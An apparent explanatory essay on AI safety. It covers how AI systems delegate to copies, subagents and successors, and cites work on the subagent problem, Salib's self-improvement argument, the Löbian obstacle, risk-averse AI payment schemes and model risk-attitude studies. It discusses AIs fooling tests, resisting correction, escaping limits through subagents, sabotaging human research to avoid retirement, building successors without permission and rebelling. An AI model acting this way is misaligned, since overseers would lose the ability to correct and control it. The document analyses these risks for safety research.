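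The choice then depends heavily on whether a company can still learn anything from its tests. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If a particular model can do this, a passed test should hardly change anyone's estimate of q, and a staged release would expose more people without better informing the next decision. A principal that follows expected value could still go ahead if it thought the danger small enough, but one that follows the worst-case rule would have to wait until researchers found a kind of evidence that the model could not fake.

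## When an AI system creates other agents

An AI system with more work than it can do alone can create other agents to help. Like a laboratory, it has to weigh the added capacity against the loss of some control over how the work gets done. How much control it loses depends on how it creates the agents.

An AI system loses the least control when it runs an exact copy of itself. The copy has the same parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so it has the same skills and goals as the original. But copies working on different tasks see different information, and they can duplicate or undo each other's work. They also share blind spots, so a copy is poorly suited to checking the original's work.

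When an AI system instructs a subagent that runs on a different model, it chooses the subagent's task and permissions, and can usually stop it. But the system did not choose how developers trained the subagent, so it has to judge from experience what the subagent can do.

Training a stronger successor involves the greatest loss of control. Training rewards behaviour without directly setting the successor's goals, and a successor capable enough to be worth building may also be able to resist correction.

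People can lose control even when the AI system keeps almost all of its own. A system that starts a thousand copies of itself may be able to rely on all of them, but its human principal then has a thousand agents to supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors.

### Authority along a chain

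A subagent can also delegate part of its task, so authority can end up many handovers away from the person who granted it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Current AI systems have a wide zone of indifference because they generally comply with any request that does not break a firm safety rule. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass down a chain of agents unnoticed. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving what the person meant, the chance falls to 77% after five handovers and 60% after ten.

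The paper recommends that agents question an ambiguous request, or ask a person about it, even when the request breaks no rule. The need for this depends on the task. An agent can safely let a subagent it doesn't trust write a mathematical proof, because software can check the result. It should be much more careful about letting one delete a database or make a financial trade.

A large difference in ability between two agents can also cause errors. Researchers in aviation and medicine have found that senior staff sometimes overestimate what junior staff know, and that junior staff are reluctant to object. A capable agent could likewise give a weaker one incomplete instructions, and the weaker one might be too compliant to say so. These comparisons show possible errors but don't establish how often AI agents make them.

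A limit on one agent may also fail to apply to the agents it creates. Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* gives the example of an agent that must achieve a goal with limited computing. It could stay within the limit and still create another agent with the same goal but no limit. Similarly, an agent designed to switch itself off after finishing a job has no reason to switch off the agents it started.

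Forbidding subagents would require defining them, which Armstrong considers almost impossible. A company, an employee or scattered pieces of code that occasionally communicate might all count. Armstrong sees more promise in limiting an agent's total influence on the world, including its influence through other agents, but that requires defining influence without loopholes. In everyday use, a principal can avoid some of the problem by placing limits outside the agent, such as a spending cap on an account that all its subagents share. This works only for resources the principal controls.

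### Reasons not to build a successor

Many people who worry about AI expect capable systems to improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they probably will if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) argues that most systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor might have different goals and would then threaten its creator for the same reasons it would threaten people. Salib says words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how these systems would act.

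His main example is an AI system that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but may instead have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. If it trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, the successor may learn to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but its creator values bending and would regard it as a dangerous failure. Training a successor with the same reward therefore does not guarantee that it will have the same goal as its creator.

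Researchers have observed this kind of error in an AI system they trained to open chests with keys in a virtual environment. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When they moved the system to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to value both keys and opened chests.

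Exact copies largely avoid this problem because they need no new training. Making a copy with different goals would be harder, since the system would have to change the parameters without damaging the copy's abilities. Salib replies that a goal may refer to the system that has it. If a system values only the metal it bends itself, its copy will value only the metal the copy bends, and the two will compete. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

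That reply is weaker for agents that manage other agents, because their training can reward them for what the whole group produces. A goal such as repairing a program also doesn't have to depend on who repairs it. Salib also objects that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intend. This is a good reason for a system to be careful about making copies, but not to refuse to make them.

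Faster hardware would leave a system's parameters unchanged too. Salib answers that a system might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that running much faster could give it new priorities. But a system that can rent more computers doesn't need a factory. Salib also acknowledges that millions of human-level systems could amount to superintelligence if people let them coordinate freely. Capabilities could therefore grow a great deal without anyone having to align a new model.

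Salib's prediction also depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities. He expects them to understand the danger of a misaligned successor first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to align a successor. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems follow the same order, they will stop improving themselves at roughly human ability until they have solved alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say". Other orders look more dangerous, but Salib thinks most are likely only in a safer world. For example, AI systems would probably learn alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were the easier problem, in which case people should be able to solve it soon.

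So far, AI systems seem to have had little say in whether they help build new ones. OpenAI's agents already monitor the training of new models because its staff give them that work, and progress has not levelled off. This doesn't refute Salib, who writes about systems that would improve themselves to pursue their own goals. But a system's reasons for refusing make no difference if it does what its principal asks.

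Even a system that understands the danger and has goals to protect might create a successor. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of its goal by itself. A successor would take over its work and achieve 100 units if it shared the goal, or none if it did not.

| Rule the system follows | When it creates the successor |
|---|---|
| Expected value | If the chance of a shared goal is above 10% |
| Squared probabilities | If the chance is above 32% |
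| Maximin | Only if a shared goal is certain |
| Minimax regret | Whatever the chance, since its largest regret is 10 from creating and 90 from refusing |

Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if success is unlikely or the system is cautious, and only if refusing is reasonably safe. If people were about to retire the system, so that it could achieve only 1 unit by itself, the thresholds in the first two rows would fall to 1% and 10%. Salib points out that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. The same prospect would give a system that could not obstruct research a reason to risk creating a successor.

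Several systems might also build successors because each expects the others to do so, like the two careful laboratories that both created agents. Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, since they might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. He adds that they might sabotage human research to stop people from building better models. Sabotage would slow progress, but a system willing to do it would already be acting against its principals. Salib's argument is a good reason to think runaway self-improvement is less likely, but it does much less to show that people would be safe.

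### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A system could have trouble trusting a successor even if it knew that they shared a goal, because it would also have to trust the successor's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a formal version of this problem in 2013. They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all of the successor's future proofs in advance, so it has to establish that anything the successor proves is true.

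A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this when the successor uses the same axioms. By the theorem, the axioms can prove "if the axioms prove S, then S is true" only if they also prove S itself. An agent that could prove this conditional for every statement S could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one weaker than itself, so each generation can prove less than the last. A successor with stronger axioms is at least as hard to approve as an equal one. *Tiling agents*, an introduction to the subject, calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that create similar agents in a repeating pattern.

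Later work avoided the obstacle in some cases. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes an earlier proof, by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, that certain agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. The paper extends the result to environments that can be represented by a particular kind of causal graph, a diagram of what influences what.

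The obstacle does not stop today's AI systems from creating successors, because they act without waiting for proof. A system that acts on expected value needs only a high enough probability that its successor will reason well. The result matters more for anyone who hopes for a guarantee that an AI system will never build an untrustworthy successor, since that is hard to obtain even for idealised agents with fully specified goals.

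### Paying a cautious system

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. A misaligned system with this training might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. The paper recommends the same form of utility function as in the comparison with maximin, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α is its degree of caution. In the paper's main example, α is 0.01, so the system prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100.

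| Option | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | $40 | 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330 |
| Half chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $50 | 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.316 |

This system's utility can't exceed 1, however wealthy it becomes, so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it thinks people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay, $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it thinks the chance is 90%, about $81 is enough. But no payment will work if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. A risk-neutral system would want more than half the universe even if it were certain of being paid.

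The same calculation applies to a successor that the system might build without permission. Suppose the system is certain to receive $394 if it cooperates. The successor would bring it unlimited wealth if their goals matched and leave it with nothing if they did not. The payment has a utility of 0.98, so the system should build the successor only if it is more than 98% sure that their goals match. A risk-neutral system that would gain even $1 million from a match would build the successor if the chance of a match were above 0.04%.

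The cautious system would still create ordinary subagents. If the payoffs in version A were in dollars, it would accept a certain loss of $1 for a 5% chance of $100. In version B, it would refuse if q were above about one in a million, while a system maximizing expected value would refuse only if q were above 0.4%.

This protection works only when the system itself would bear the loss. If a successor might harm strangers but could not reduce the system's wealth, caution about wealth would give the system no reason to avoid creating it. More caution is not always better either, since a system with an α of 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

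An exact copy would inherit the creator's attitude to risk. The recommended utility function also prevents copies from becoming bolder as a group, because anyone who uses it and would refuse each of several independent gambles would also refuse them all together. Copies that squared probabilities might each refuse version A but agree as a group to accept it, as in the earlier example of a thousand agents.

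However, copies could make the payments more expensive. *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A million copies that each cared only about their own pay would need about $100,000 a day. If they cared equally about one another's pay, paying one of them would be enough, but the proposal recommends paying each copy in case they don't.

A newly trained successor might not inherit its creator's caution. The creator would have a reason to pass it on, since a bolder successor would take gambles that the creator would reject. But the creator would face the problem that Salib describes, because rewarding cautious choices might teach the successor something else. According to the proposal, risk aversion is easier to teach than most goals, since a trainer can calculate the right answer to each gamble and many degrees of caution would be good enough. These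 advantages should help an AI system training a successor as much as they help a company. A company should still test each new model rather than assume that a cautious creator will produce a cautious successor.

Some evidence suggests that training can make models cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites experiments in which risk aversion learned from small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's character could make it risk-averse in unfamiliar settings, and that the amount of training text mattered most. The models were fairly small (9 to 31 billion parameters), and the paper leaves open whether their preferences were consistent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

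### How cautious current models are

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of 547 people and 54 language models that nobody had trained to be risk-averse. It used choices between a sure payment and a lottery, surveys about activities such as skydiving, and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career. The 29 models that were capable and consistent enough for the main analysis were slightly more cautious than the people, and differed less from one another than the people did.

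The survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice would be, but the lottery choices did not. For each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale of willingness to take risks, a model recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. When the lottery prize was $10, many models treated the choice as a math problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. Larger prizes revealed more differences between models, but those choices did not match the advice either. Most of Anthropic's models, for example, were relatively willing to take risks in the survey but relatively cautious in the large lotteries.

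*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. The researchers recorded both how dangerous each model or person thought the situation was and what they then chose to do, to separate caution from a mistaken view of the danger. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. This is modest evidence of a stable attitude to risk, since there were few models and the order was fully consistent only after the researchers excluded Grok 4.

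An older study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), found that GPT-4o and o1-mini made more cautious lottery choices than the people they were supposed to imitate. The models' choices also depended on whether the questions were in English or Chinese.

None of these three studies directly tested whether a model would create another agent. OpenAI's figures show that agents often start subagents in ordinary work, but not whether they consider the risk. Researchers could test this more directly by letting a model choose between doing a task itself, with a known chance of success, and giving it to a subagent that would probably do better but might cause a large loss. They could vary the size and probability of the loss and compare the model's decisions with its choices between lotteries.

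Such a test would be especially useful for the proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*. One training method it suggests is to have models choose between gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a model's choices between gambles can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, although they did not study models trained in this way. Before relying on the method, a company would therefore need to check whether it also made models cautious about creating agents.
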